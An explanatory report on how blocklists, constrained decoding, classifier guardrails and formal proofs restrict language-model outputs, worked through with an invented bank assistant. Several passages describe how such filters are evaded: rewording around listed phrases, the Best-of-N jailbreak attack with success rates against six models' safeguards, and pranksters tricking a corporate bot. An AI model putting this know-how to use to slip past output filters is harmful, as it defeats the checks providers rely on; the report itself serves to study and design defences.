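# Blocklists and formal guarantees as ways to restrict what AI models output

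## What is a blocklist, and what is a restriction on meaning?

A blocklist is a list of items that an AI model's output may not contain. An entry can be a word, a phrase, a character pattern, the fingerprint of a known text or image, a topic, or a whole capability such as running code. Anything not on the list is allowed. Blocklists are older than language models. Mail servers reject messages from listed addresses, websites reject common passwords, and internet forums have long filtered members' posts for listed words. Companies that offer language models now use similar lists to filter what passes between the model and its users.

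People who write a blocklist usually want to restrict what the output means, not just which words it contains. Suppose a bank's customer assistant must not recommend particular investments. The bank can list phrases that appear in recommendations, and a program can find those phrases every time, but the assistant could make the same recommendation in other words. Another approach is to state precisely what the system must never do and then prove that it never does it. Such a proof is called a formal guarantee, and it is difficult because someone must first define precisely what counts as a recommendation. How far can a blocklist or a proof enforce a rule about meaning?

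### How a model produces text, and where a filter can sit

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, the model computes P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A decoding rule then picks the next token. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025) lists among the common rules greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token, and top-k and nucleus sampling, which draw at random from the more probable ones. The chosen token is added to the context, and the model repeats the computation until it produces a special end token or reaches a length limit.

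Because of the random draws, one prompt can lead to many different answers. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) writes the output as G(u, r), where u is the prompt and r is the seed that fixes the random choices. A rule about what the assistant may never write has to hold for every r, so a bank that tries a prompt once and gets an acceptable answer has checked only one value of r.

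A filter is any program that inspects an output and blocks or passes it. Blocklists are filters, and so are learned classifiers, such as those Microsoft runs on prompts and answers in its Azure OpenAI Service. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, a documentation page for a filtering library, names five places for such checks: the user's input, the documents the system retrieves, the course of the conversation, calls to outside tools, and the model's response. Checks on the input and the response are the most common. A filter can also run during generation, which is not one of the five.

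A filter on the prompt acts earliest, so it can reject "Should I invest in gold?" before the model has computed anything. But it runs before there is an answer to check, and an innocent question about savings accounts may well lead the model to recommend a fund.

Filtering during generation is called constrained decoding. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the process. At each step, a program called a completion engine tests every token in the vocabulary as a continuation of the text so far and returns a mask of ones and zeros. Tokens that fail the test get probability zero, and the decoding rule draws from the rest. In *Decode-Time Grammars*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stress that the mask makes a continuation impossible, while prompting or further training can only make it unlikely. A rule like the bank's is hard to enforce this way because the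 engine has only the beginning of a sentence to test. After "You should buy", the next token may start the name of a company or "nothing until you have read the prospectus".

A filter on finished output can check the whole text, but the user has to wait for it. Many services instead send an answer in pieces as the model produces it, so they must choose between delaying the pieces and showing text that hasn't been checked. *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, a page in the documentation for Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes both options. The default mode holds each piece back until the filter has scanned it, which causes some delay. The other mode sends pieces immediately and cuts the answer off if the scan finds a problem, but by then the customer may already have read the text the filter was meant to block.

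The last place is the action that an output triggers. A monitor is a program that watches a running system's actions and can stop any of them. If the bank's assistant could place orders on an exchange, a monitor could halt every order without reading the conversation. It could not stop recommendations, which take effect when the customer reads them. Amer and colleagues make the same distinction. Monitoring is easy when the violation is an action that the monitor observes and can stop. But if the violation is the delivery of a text, the monitor has to judge the text, which is the same problem a filter faces.

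### Form and meaning

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) uses the word "censorship" for any method by which a provider regulates a model's inputs or outputs under chosen constraints. Syntactic constraints concern the string itself, such as a ban on ethnic slurs from a provided set. Semantic constraints concern the content, such as a requirement that an output "does not provide instructions on how to perform illegal activities". In this report, a syntactic restriction is a rule that a program can check from the characters of the output alone, and a semantic restriction is a rule about what the output means, does or enables, regardless of its wording.

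Their formal version is short. Let Σ* be the set of all strings that the model's tokens can form, and let P be the subset that the provider permits. The mechanism is then a function f:

f(x) = x if x is in P, and f(x) = x′ otherwise,

where x′ is some permitted replacement, such as "I am unable to answer". The formula is the same for slurs and for illegal acts. What differs is the work of finding out whether x is in P. For the slurs a program searches the string. For the illegal acts it has to establish what the string would tell a reader.

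A fairly good way to tell the two kinds of rule apart is to check whether the rule still applies after a text is rewritten. Glukhov and colleagues require that a semantic restriction forbidding a text x also forbid g(x) for any reversible transformation g that the recipient knows how to reverse. A ban on stock tips, for example, also covers a tip translated into Portuguese if the customer reads Portuguese. A ban on listed slurs fails this test because rewriting can remove the slur and leave an output that the rule permits. The condition about the recipient is awkward because it makes the result depend on a person as well as a text. Amer and colleagues avoid this by treating the forbidden outputs as a fixed set of strings and considering the recipient separately.

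They also split "meaning" into layers. Beyond its form, an output can be true or false, have an effect when a computer runs it, and lead a recipient to act. The bank's rule belongs mostly to the last layer, because the bank objects to what a recommendation could lead a customer to do, even if the recommendation is true and no computer runs it.

One AWS product offers both kinds of restriction. *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes a word filter that takes up to 10,000 entries of at most three words each and blocks exact matches in prompts and responses. *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* describes a restriction on meaning. The customer defines a topic in at most 200 characters and may add up to five sample phrases, and the service evaluates each text against the definition in context. AWS gives the example of a bank that wants its assistant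 to avoid investment advice, and it warns customers against using topics to catch single words.

A list of up to 30 denied topics is also a blocklist, because the filter passes anything that falls under none of them. So a restriction isn't syntactic just because it is a list. Finding an exact match for "strong buy" only requires comparing characters, but to match the topic "Investment Advice" the service has to classify the text by its meaning, and it can get this wrong.

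### Two defaults

An allowlist is the reverse of a blocklist. It holds the permitted items, and the filter blocks everything else. An output that nobody thought of therefore gets past a blocklist but not an allowlist. Nearly all language outputs are of this kind, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different texts of twenty tokens, and the author of a list has considered almost none of them.

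Allowlists work well when someone can list every permitted item. When Zhang and colleagues let a model fill in column names freely in database queries, all 90 queries in one test set named a column that the database did not have. Their fix reads the real column names from the database during generation and masks out everything else, so the model cannot name a missing column. The model still determines what the query requests.

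No one can write out every acceptable answer a bank's assistant could give, but a provider can restrict the assistant to a smaller set. Glukhov and colleagues describe an allowlist of templates, which are approved sentences with slots for details such as names and dates. One template, for an email assistant, says that a sender requests a meeting, with slots for the sender, time and topic. The set is small enough for people to vet every template, but the filter also blocks a great many safe strings. If the provider also restricts inputs to templates and removes the randomness from generation, a lookup table can replace the model, which is safe but greatly limits what the assistant can do.

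### Misses, false alarms and the two easy filters

A policy is the set of forbidden outputs, and the bank in the example could choose among several. AWS defines investment advice broadly enough to include inquiries about allocating funds. Another AWS page, *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, describes a banking application that blocks *illegal* investment advice, which is a much narrower category. The rule against recommending particular investments is a third policy. It allows the assistant to explain how a bond differs from a share but forbids stock tips, whether or not they are legal.

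A filter can pass a forbidden output (a miss) or block a permitted one (a false alarm). Suppose the bank's blocklist has two entries, "you should buy" and "strong buy", and ignores capitalization. Halden Shipping is an invented company.

| Output | Under the bank's policy | What the filter does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You should buy Halden Shipping." | forbidden | blocks | correct |
| "If it were my money, it would be in Halden Shipping by Friday." | forbidden | passes | miss |
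| "I can't tell you whether you should buy Halden Shipping." | permitted | blocks | false alarm |
| "A share is a part-ownership of a company." | permitted | passes | correct |

The third row is the assistant doing exactly what the bank asked of it.

Amer and colleagues model a filter, which they call a guard, as a computable function F(u, w) of the prompt u and the output w that equals 1 to block the output and 0 to pass it. A guard is sound if it has no misses, meaning that it blocks every forbidden output the model can produce on any prompt. It is permissive if it has no false alarms, meaning that it passes every permitted output the model can produce. It is exact if it is both sound and permissive.

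Either property is easy to achieve alone. A function that always returns 1 is sound because it blocks everything, including every forbidden output. For example, an assistant that refuses to answer any customer never recommends a share. A function that always returns 0 is permissive because it never blocks a permitted output. If a vendor claims that a filter stops all investment advice, a buyer can't judge the filter without also knowing how many ordinary answers it stops. Achieving both properties at once is hard, and Amer and colleagues prove that for some policies, under stated assumptions about the model, no filter can do it.

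The definitions also depend on the model, because "every forbidden output" means every forbidden output that the model can produce. A filter that was sound for last year's assistant may miss forbidden outputs when the bank installs a new model with a wider range of phrasing, even if the filter and the policy haven't changed.

### What a formal guarantee is

A formal guarantee is a proof that a stated property holds in every case within stated assumptions. Constrained decoding provides a simple example. If the engine enforces its grammar exactly, any text the model completes conforms to that grammar, whatever the prompt or random draws. Zhang and colleagues note that the guarantee does not ensure that the model will finish or that a program it writes will be correct. Another kind of proof, called a certificate, bounds how likely a model is to produce given outputs.

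A measured success rate differs from a formal guarantee. If the bank tries 1,000 prompts, drawn at random from what its customers ask, and finds no miss, the usual statistical rule lets it be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 0.3%. At 100,000 answers a day, that still allows nearly 300 recommendations. The figure holds for customers who keep asking the same sorts of questions. It gives no protection against someone who picks prompts to elicit a recommendation, a point that Amer and colleagues make about average error in general.

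A measurement can be more useful than a proof. The same paper shows that a program can check a text for a finite list of banned phrases exactly, in a number of steps equal to the length of the text. So the bank can have a guarantee that no answer will contain any of its 10,000 phrases, however cunning the customer, and still send out the text in the second row of the table. A classifier with a measured miss rate of 1% comes with no proof, but the bank might reasonably prefer it because it checks for recommendations rather than phrases.

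## How is a list matched against a model's output, and what does a match guarantee?

A filter that checks answers against a list first puts the answer and the entries into a standard form, so that a capital letter or a different word ending doesn't prevent a match. It then searches the answer for every entry. For a plain list of phrases, the search is error-free, so the bank in the example can know exactly which strings its filter will stop.

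### Putting the text into a standard form

The first step is normalization. Its simplest part converts capital letters to lowercase. The next part deals with Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. Unicode often has two encodings for what a reader sees as one character. For example, é can be a single code, or an e followed by a code for the accent. A program that compares codes treats the two as different, so the standard defines normal forms that convert one into the other. The stricter forms also convert variants such as full-width letters into ordinary ones. None of the forms merges look-alike letters from different alphabets.

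The last part reduces words to their roots. A stemmer cuts off endings by rule, while a lemmatizer looks up the dictionary form, so it can turn "bought" into "buy". NVIDIA uses a lemmatizer in Cosmos, a family of models that generate video for training robots and self-driving cars. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes a program that reduces each word of the user's prompt to its root, compares the result with a hard-coded list of objectionable words, and rejects the whole prompt if any word matches. According to NVIDIA's documentation page *Cosmos Guardrail*, the list also applies to "upsampled" prompts, which are longer versions that a language model writes from what the user typed. The list therefore checks some generated text but not the video, which has no words to look up.

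In *FLAME*, Bakulin, Kopanichuk and colleagues (2025) describe a list used to check a model's answers in a medical chat service. Their program reduces every word to a normal form and splits the message into sequences of one, two and three words. For example, "My stomach hurts" yields the two-word sequences "i stomach" and "stomach hurt".

Normalization makes every entry match more text, some of it harmless. If the bank lists "buy shares" and its filter reduces words to their roots, the filter also blocks "The bank bought shares in Halden Shipping in 2019", even though that sentence is not a recommendation.

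### Searching for every entry at once

The simplest way to search is to compare each entry with the text at every position. The time this takes grows with the number of entries multiplied by the length of the text, so checking 10,000 entries against an answer of 2,000 characters takes at least 20 million comparisons.

Aho and Corasick (1975, *Efficient String Matching*) found a much faster method while working on a program that searched a library's citation index. Their algorithm builds a single machine, now called an Aho-Corasick automaton, from all the entries and then reads the text once. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, and each state records how much of an entry the latest text has matched. The version below works on whole words instead of characters, as the original does, and uses two entries from the bank's list, "you should buy" and "buy shares".

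```
0 --you--> 1 --should--> 2 --buy--> 3   match: "you should buy"
|                                   :
|                                   :  failure link
|                                   v
+---------------buy---------------> 4 --shares--> 5   match: "buy shares"
```

The machine starts in state 0 and follows the arrow for each word it reads. If state 0 has no arrow for a word, the machine stays there. If any other state has no arrow for the word, the machine follows that state's failure link and tries the same word again from the new state. The link leads to the longest ending of the matched text that is also the beginning of an entry. In state 3 the matched text is "you should buy". No entry begins with "should buy", but one begins with "buy", so the link leads to state 4. The links from states 1, 2, 4 and 5 lead to state 0.

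Here is what happens with "you should buy shares":

| Word read | Moves | Match |
|---|---|---|
| you | 0 → 1 | none |
| should | 1 → 2 | none |
| buy | 2 → 3 | "you should buy" |
| shares | 3 → 4 by the failure link, then 4 → 5 | "buy shares" |

Without the link, the machine would have to go back and read "buy" a second time to find the overlapping phrase.

Each word takes the machine at most one step further from the start, and each failure link takes it at least one step back, so it follows fewer links than it reads words. Aho and Corasick prove that a text of n symbols needs fewer than 2n moves, however many entries the list has. The four words above need five moves. Reporting the matches takes more time, so the total grows with the length of the text plus the number of matches. A filter that only has to block can stop at the first match. Building the machine takes time proportional to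 the combined length of the entries. In the library program, the computing time for a search with 15 keywords fell from 0.79 hours to 0.18. Increasing the list from 15 keywords to 24 raised the old program's time by about 60% and the new one's by about 17%.

A search on characters also finds entries inside longer words. The library program had this problem with "ion", which occurs in "motion", so Aho and Corasick let the user choose, for each keyword, whether letters could come before or after it. Without that option, a bank that lists "short" because of short selling would block every answer containing "shortly".

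If all entries are short, a filter doesn't need the automaton. Bakulin and colleagues limit entries to three words and look up each sequence of one to three words from the message in a stored set of about 100,000 entries. A message of m words has at most 3m − 3 such sequences, so the checking time again depends on the length of the message and hardly on the length of the list. In production, a check took 4.3 milliseconds on average and used a tenth of one processor core.

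The machine matches the list quickly and correctly in each of the following examples, but the filter still passes advice in wording the bank never listed or blocks a refusal to give advice. "Put your savings into Halden Shipping this week" leaves the machine in state 0 throughout, so the filter passes it. "You should certainly buy Halden Shipping" takes the machine to state 2, back to 0 at "certainly", to state 4 at "buy" and then back to 0, so the filter passes it too. "The bank can't advise you on whether you should buy bonds" reaches state 3, so the filter blocks it even though it is a refusal.

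### What the guarantee covers

Amer and colleagues derive the exact check for banned phrases from a more general result about regular languages. A regular language is a set of strings that a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed, finite number of states, can recognize. Let L be a regular language of banned phrasings, and let B be the set of all outputs that contain a member of L as an unbroken run of characters. Then B is also regular, so a finite automaton can decide whether an output w is in B. The policy is therefore decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always correctly determine whether an output is banned. The exact filter runs this algorithm, blocking w if it is in B and passing it otherwise. Every finite list is a regular language, so the result applies to the bank's list.

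This direction of the argument holds for any model. The filter classifies every possible string correctly, so it remains exact even if the bank replaces its assistant. The result also holds with normalization, because the policy becomes "outputs whose normalized form contains an entry", and a program can compute the normalized form.

Any deterministic filter that always finishes, even a very bad one, is exact with respect to the set of texts it blocks, because this means only that the filter blocks what it blocks. The result is useful for a list because a person can read the entries and know the blocked set without running the program. But the person knows only a set of strings, and the proof doesn't establish which of them are recommendations.

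Regular patterns can take some context into account. Amer and colleagues give the example of a policy that forbids a word unless a particular second word comes right after it. An exception can also depend on the word before, so the bank could block "you should buy" except after "whether". The refusal about bonds would then pass, but so would "Don't ask whether you should buy Halden Shipping, ask how much."

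Some rules about form need more memory than any finite-state machine has. For example, no finite-state machine can check that brackets are correctly matched when they can be nested to any depth. Other algorithms can check this, so rules of this sort are still decidable.

### Enforcing a list while the model writes

A filter can also apply the list during generation by masking forbidden tokens. *GRID* (2026), a paper on generating database queries, describes the usual implementation. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and before randomly drawing the next token, the program replaces each forbidden token's score with minus infinity. Because a token's probability is proportional to e raised to its score, the forbidden tokens then have probability zero.

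For a blocklist, the mask has to remove every token that would complete an entry. The program keeps the automaton's state for the text so far. From that state, it runs each vocabulary token's characters through the automaton and masks the token if this produces a match. For example, after "you should", it masks " buy".

Looking up the tokens that spell "buy" once and banning only those doesn't work, because one string can have several tokenizations. As *Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains, many tokens can be split into smaller tokens that are also in the vocabulary. If all the pieces are in the vocabulary, "buy" can be written in four ways: buy, b + uy, bu + y, and b + u + y. In general, a string of m characters has up to 2^(m−1) tokenizations. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) represents them as a diagram in which the nodes are positions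 in the string and the arrows are tokens. Every path from the start of the string to the end is a tokenization, and all of them decode to the same text.

Models rarely produce a string through an unusual sequence of tokens. When the tokenizer prepares text for training, it always splits a given string the same way, called the canonical tokenization. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) reports that this tokenization holds most of a string's probability. Much of the rest belongs to sequences that differ from it by one split token. But *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that the formula for turning scores into probabilities gives every token sequence a probability above zero. A mask that removes only the canonical tokenization also makes the alternatives more likely, since the remaining probabilities must again add up to one.

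Checking characters, as described above, solves this problem. The mask still works on token numbers, and *GRID* notes that two tokens with different numbers can have the same spelling, so the program has to mask both.

A mask of this kind guarantees that no listed phrase appears, but it can damage the sentence. If the model has written "buy sh" and the next token, "ares", is masked, the model has to continue "sh" some other way. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026), a stress test for language models, measured the effect of such mid-word masking on 100 questions from GSM8K, a collection of school math problems. Accuracy fell to between 1% and 5% in all four model families. Gemma-3-12B fell to 1%, but it still got 81% right when the masks applied only at the beginnings of words, even though those masks intervened much more often. A blocklist would intervene far less than this test did, so the bank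 needn't expect a similar drop in its assistant's accuracy, though a sentence in which the mask acts might still come out garbled.

*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways around the problem by having models play an Italian version of Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using certain other words. Before generation starts, one method bans every token that shares its beginning with the root of a forbidden word. This can ban far too many tokens. One card forbade "per la miseria", an exclamation that contains the words for "for" and "the", so the program banned 2,171 tokens, including pieces of unrelated words such as "larghezza" (width). The method banned an average of 469 tokens per card, from a vocabulary of 262,145.

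The other method lets the model finish each word and then compares the word's root with the list. If the root is on the list, the program goes back to the word's first token, bans that token at that position and continues. This avoids needless bans but takes extra computation whenever the program goes back.

Both methods worked better than instructions alone, except when the model could reason before answering. Gemma 3 4B produced a valid description for 34.0% of the cards with no restriction, 91.2% when the prompt contained the forbidden words, 98.5% with the ban in advance and 96.4% with backtracking. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answered without reasoning first, it produced valid descriptions for 72.2% of the cards with instructions, 82.5% with the ban and 82.0% with backtracking. When it could reason first, the figures were 97.4% with instructions, 92.3% with the ban and 87.1% with backtracking.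 Nearly all the failures under the two methods were descriptions that contained the target word, which was not on the blocklist.

Candussio and colleagues also asked eight people to guess the target words. They guessed 38.1% from descriptions written under generation-time constraints and 23.4% from those written with instructions alone. The sample is small, and people did far better with descriptions by other people, but there is no sign here that removing the listed words made the concept harder to convey. A bank using a blocklist, unlike a Taboo player, wants to prevent the concept from being conveyed.

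### Holding back streamed text

A service that sends its answer in pieces must not send the beginning of a phrase it may later have to block. It can use an automaton to work out how much text to hold back. Aho and Corasick prove that after each symbol, the automaton's state corresponds to the longest ending of the text so far that is also the beginning of an entry. Any match still to come can't start before that ending, so the service can safely send everything that precedes it.

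When the bank's assistant has written "you should", the machine is in state 2 and the service holds back both words. If the next word is "diversify", the machine returns to state 0 and the service can send all three words. If the next word is "buy", the customer sees none of the phrase. With entries of at most three words, as in Bakulin and colleagues' filter, the service needs to hold back at most two complete words and the one in progress.

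A rule about meaning has no such limit. "Halden Shipping has had a good year" is harmless as news, but the next sentence can make it the start of a recommendation.

### Looser kinds of match

The bank can reduce its misses by making the comparison less strict. How much of the guarantee survives depends on what it compares.

Regular expressions, a notation for patterns, lose the least. A single entry such as `you should (really |certainly )?buy` covers three phrases. The patterns are regular, so the exactness result still applies, but the search can take more time or memory. For an expression of length r and a text of length n, Aho and Corasick describe one method that takes time proportional to r × n. Another turns the expression into a machine that reads the text in n steps, but this machine can have on the order of 2^r states, or about a billion for an expression of 30 symbols. Long expressions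 are also hard to read, and the guarantee is less useful if nobody can tell what it covers.

For images and other files, an entry is usually a fingerprint, a short number that a program computes from the file. Identical files always have the same fingerprint, and with a cryptographic hash different files almost never do. A service can therefore check for known illegal images without keeping copies of them. But changing a single pixel changes the hash. Perceptual fingerprints allow for small changes by giving similar images similar numbers, and the filter blocks anything within a set distance of an entry. It sometimes blocks an innocent picture whose number happens to be close. Neither kind of fingerprint can identify an image that nobody has found and listed.

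The counterpart for text is similarity to listed examples. A model turns each text into a vector, a long row of numbers, in such a way that texts with related meanings tend to get vectors pointing in similar directions. If e(w) is the vector of the output w and x₁, …, xₖ are the examples, the filter blocks w when

max cos(e(w), e(xᵢ)) ≥ τ,

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, the maximum runs over all the examples, and τ is a threshold that the bank chooses. "Put your savings into Halden Shipping" may well score high against "You should buy Halden Shipping" although they share only the company's name. So may the refusal to say whether you should buy it, which shares nearly all the words. Lowering τ means fewer misses and more false alarms. Whatever value the bank picks, the filter blocks a definite set of texts, but no one can describe that set except by running the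 filter.

### Classifiers that work from a list of categories

A filter can also compare the output with a written description of what the policy forbids. The usual tool is a language model further trained as a classifier. According to its documentation, one such model from NVIDIA, based on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, takes as input an instruction and a taxonomy of unsafe risks. The filter puts these and the text to be checked into a single prompt. The classifier then generates a verdict, typically a word such as "safe" or "unsafe" and the categories that apply. Like a list of denied topics, the taxonomy is a blocklist in which each entry describes a meaning.

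Behind its keyword list, Cosmos has a classifier of this type, a version of Meta's Llama Guard that NVIDIA trained further on 13 categories of risk. Cosmos rejects prompts that fall under any of 11 of them, from violence to profanity. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* explains that Cosmos uses the defensive version of the classifier rather than the permissive one because its boundary is tighter. The choice matters for any guarantee, since the classifier's training, as well as the written list, determines which texts pass. NVIDIA's accounts of how the two checks divide the work differ slightly. The paper calls the keyword list the first line of defense, while NVIDIA's catalog page, *cosmos 1.0 guardrail*, describes it as hand-picked words for corner cases.

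Newer classifiers follow the same design. NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025) describes another model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* describes a smaller model that lets developers write their own policies, such as "no financial advice". The bank could write that its assistant must not recommend particular investments but may explain how they work. The phrase list allows "Put your savings into Halden Shipping this week" and blocks the refusal about bonds. A classifier with the bank's policy has a fair chance of getting both right, but the bank would have to measure how often it does.

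Even a filter with a low error rate can raise frequent false alarms if it runs many times. In Cosmos, a classifier examines every frame of a generated video, and one unsafe frame flags the whole video. Bakulin and colleagues calculate that if a filter wrongly blocks a share p of harmless messages and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in t messages is 1 − (1 − p)^t. With p at 1%, a five-message conversation has a 4.9% chance of a false alarm, and checking the user's messages as well as the model's nearly doubles that chance. The increase in their live service was smaller than the formula predicts, with the share of chat sessions that had a false alarm about 1.8 times the rate per message.

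## Where do the entries of a list come from?

A search finds every listed phrase and nothing else, so a blocklist's effectiveness depends on its entries. The bank in the example came up with "you should buy" and "strong buy" itself. Other lists come from a language model, a charity, a government standard or a programmer's own judgment of what is indecent.

### Words that people pick by hand

Kazemi (2013), in *New npm package for bot-makers*, published WordFilter, a list of words that he didn't want his automated Twitter accounts to post. These bots built sentences from found text or random dictionary words, so they could post something vile by accident. His rule was that a bot shouldn't say anything he wouldn't say himself, so the list contains racist, sexist and ableist words but leaves out common swear words, which he doesn't mind. Veale (2024), in *From Guard Rails to Epic Fails*, puts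 the list at about 70 entries. The filter treats them all alike, from the worst racial slurs to "idiot" and "crazy".

Kazemi made up for the shortness of the list by matching broadly. WordFilter blocks any text that contains an entry, even inside a longer word. He knew that this would block "Pakistan" and "homogenous", and he accepted that because new slang often builds on old slurs and he couldn't keep up with it. This is a sensible choice for a bot that posts jokes, since it can always replace a blocked joke with another. It suits a bank's assistant less well, because customers would soon notice that it couldn't name a country.

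WordFilter's broad matching doesn't catch insults made of unlisted words. Veale points out that it passes a sentence that calls all members of an ethnic group a vulgar name, because neither the group's name nor the vulgar word is on the list.

Shutterstock, a stock photography company, compiled *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* and used it to filter its search suggestions and recommendations. It chose entries by asking what it wouldn't want to suggest that people look at. The company acknowledges that the answer is subjective and varies between cultures, and it invites outsiders to add words, especially in languages other than English. IFTAS, a nonprofit that supports social network moderators, catalogs the list as covering more than 25 languages.

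Programmers have since used the Shutterstock list, which was compiled to filter search suggestions, for purposes it doesn't suit. Google researchers, for example, used it to clean C4, a large collection of web text for training language models, by dropping every page that contained a listed word. But a word that a search box shouldn't suggest to strangers may be appropriate on a page of medical or legal information.

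People can also choose a list's entries by hand to meet a measured target. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a list for filtering a model's training data to remove stories and essays about AI systems in conflict with people. The researchers labeled 529 documents, found 230 of this kind, and added terms such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator" to the list. They wanted it to match all 230 while removing less than 10% of the training data. The list also catches documents about software, ecology and the military. Because the researchers designed it around those 230 documents, matching all of them is weak evidence of how well it works on others.

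### Lists that companies and their customers write

Companies usually keep their lists secret because, according to Veale, people who know the entries can easily write around them. Outsiders can sometimes work out part of a list. In 2015, pranksters tricked Coca-Cola's Twitter bot into repeating passages from *Mein Kampf*. The company's next campaign let people add captions to animated pictures, and it used a long blocklist to restrict them. In 2016, the writer Ian Bogost ran an English dictionary through the app and noted which words it refused, including "capitalism", "igloo" and "taco". Few were offensive alone, but people could have used many of them in an ethnic insult or an attack on the company. Coca-Cola was apparently trying to block offensive sentences by blocking words they might contain, which also blocked harmless uses of those words.

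Cloud companies let each customer write a list, as with the AWS word filter. Microsoft's Azure has a similar service, and a Mozilla.ai tutorial, *Custom Blocklists with Azure Content Safety*, explains how to use it. The customer creates an empty list, adds words or phrases, and submits a text. The service then reports which entries, if any, the text contains. The tutorial's sample list contains slang used by today's children, and the tutorial also suggests listing competitors' brand names.

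The tutorial tests the slang list on *Anne of Green Gables*, a novel from 1908, and finds no matches. Testing on harmless text is good practice, but it can reveal only false alarms, and a list of new slang is unlikely to trigger any in a novel that old. The bank would learn more by testing the list on a few thousand of its assistant's past answers.

### Lists that a language model generates

A person can think of dozens or perhaps hundreds of phrases for a topic. The list of about 100,000 entries for the medical chat service came from a language model. Bakulin and colleagues' method, called FLAME, has four steps.

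1. The developers choose topics to exclude. Theirs included illegal activities such as terrorism, subjects with no place in a medical service, such as cooking and programming, and socially sensitive subjects such as politics. For each topic they also write sample requests.
2. A language model writes messages on each topic. The published procedure asks for 30 variations of a topic and then for further messages close to them in meaning. The developers used GigaChat Max, a Russian model, without its usual moderation, because a moderated model might refuse to write the messages.
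3. A program cuts every message into short normalized sequences of words, just as the finished filter does with the answers it checks.
4. The program discards sequences that are rare or short. It then runs the remaining list on 20,000 harmless messages and deletes every entry that causes a false alarm.

The paper gives two versions of the first cut in step 4. According to the text, the program removes sequences that are rare or short, but the formula keeps any sequence that occurs more than five times or has a length above four. These rules can produce very different lists, so anyone repeating the work has to choose between them.

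The bank could use the same method. It would ask a model for several hundred stock tips, cut them into phrases, and remove every phrase that also occurs in a collection of acceptable answers. "You should buy" would almost certainly be among the candidates, but it would be deleted if the collection contained even one refusal with the words "whether you should buy". Step 4 removes false alarms but causes misses, and it can delete the phrases most typical of the topic.

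Bakulin and colleagues built their list this way in a few hours, using one ordinary processor and access to an unmoderated model. The only published results are their own. On 9,178 test messages, 54% of them on a forbidden topic, the list blocked 90.9% of the forbidden messages and 1.38% of the harmless ones. Step 4 guarantees no false alarms only on the 20,000 messages used to clean the list, so the list can still block harmless messages that are new.

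In the test, 98.7% of the messages that the list blocked were actually forbidden, but this figure depends on the test's even mix of forbidden and allowed messages. If only 1% of the messages in a live service were forbidden, then out of 10,000 messages the list would correctly block about 91 and wrongly block about 137, so most of its blocks would be mistakes.

Bakulin and colleagues also tested the list against an automated attack called Best-of-N, which submits many random variations of a request until one succeeds. They translated the attack's requests into the list's language. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against each model's existing safeguards and against FLAME.

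| Model | Existing safeguards | FLAME |
|---|---|---|
| GigaChat Max | 27.7% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.4% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 100.0% | 11.3% |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 44.7% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 97.5% | 29.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 93.1% | 47.2% |

Newer models have replaced all six, but the pattern is still useful. The success rate was lowest for GigaChat, the model that had written the sample messages, and more than twelve times as high for Claude. Bakulin and colleagues conclude that a developer should build a separate list for each model. The bank would then need a new list whenever it replaced its assistant.

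### Lists from an outside body

A company can't reasonably build its own list for some kinds of material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, identifies images of child sexual abuse online and supplies its partners with a list of web addresses and image fingerprints. Each entry stands for one page or picture the foundation has found. The list is confidential because publishing it would guide people to the material. A company that uses it therefore has to trust the foundation's judgment on every entry, and it could not lawfully collect the pictures to check for itself.

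BT, Britain's largest internet provider, began to block the listed addresses in 2004 with a system called Cleanfeed. The foundation lists individual pages rather than whole sites, and comparing every customer request with a list of pages would have taken a lot of computing. Cleanfeed therefore first did a quick check of whether a request was going to a server that might host a listed page. It sent only those requests to a second machine, which compared the exact address with the list.

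The selection rule is narrow. The foundation also took reports of racial hatred until 2011, but the address list doesn't cover that material. The blocking system, however, can block any address. In 2011 film studios obtained a court order that made BT use Cleanfeed to block Newzbin2, a site that indexed pirated films, even though it was never added to the foundation's list.

Fingerprints match only known images, so the list is of limited use for checking the new pictures that an image generator makes. A developer can still use the fingerprints to keep known images out of the training data and to check pictures that users upload.

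### Lists that Chinese standards call for

China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, specifies how large a blocklist should be for companies that offer generative AI to the public. Under its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a provider keeps a "keyword library" that has at least 10,000 entries and covers at least 17 listed risks. Eight of the risks concern what the document calls socialist core values, and they include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the image of the state, and promoting terrorism or obscenity. Each of these eight should have at least 200 entries. The other nine risks are forms of discrimination, and each should have at least 100. The provider should update the library at least once a week.

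The minimums for the individual risks add up to only 2,500, so a provider can distribute the remaining 7,500 entries as it likes. TC260 describes each risk by its meaning, as in "ethnic discrimination", but supplies no keywords, so the provider has to turn the description into words. A count is easy to check but is a weak measure of coverage, because a provider with FLAME's software could produce 10,000 entries in an afternoon, and they might all be poor.

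The document requires the library to be comprehensive, representative and up to date, using the word "shall". It only recommends the numbers and the weekly update, using "should", and states that failing a "should" provision doesn't affect the overall result of a provider's safety assessment.

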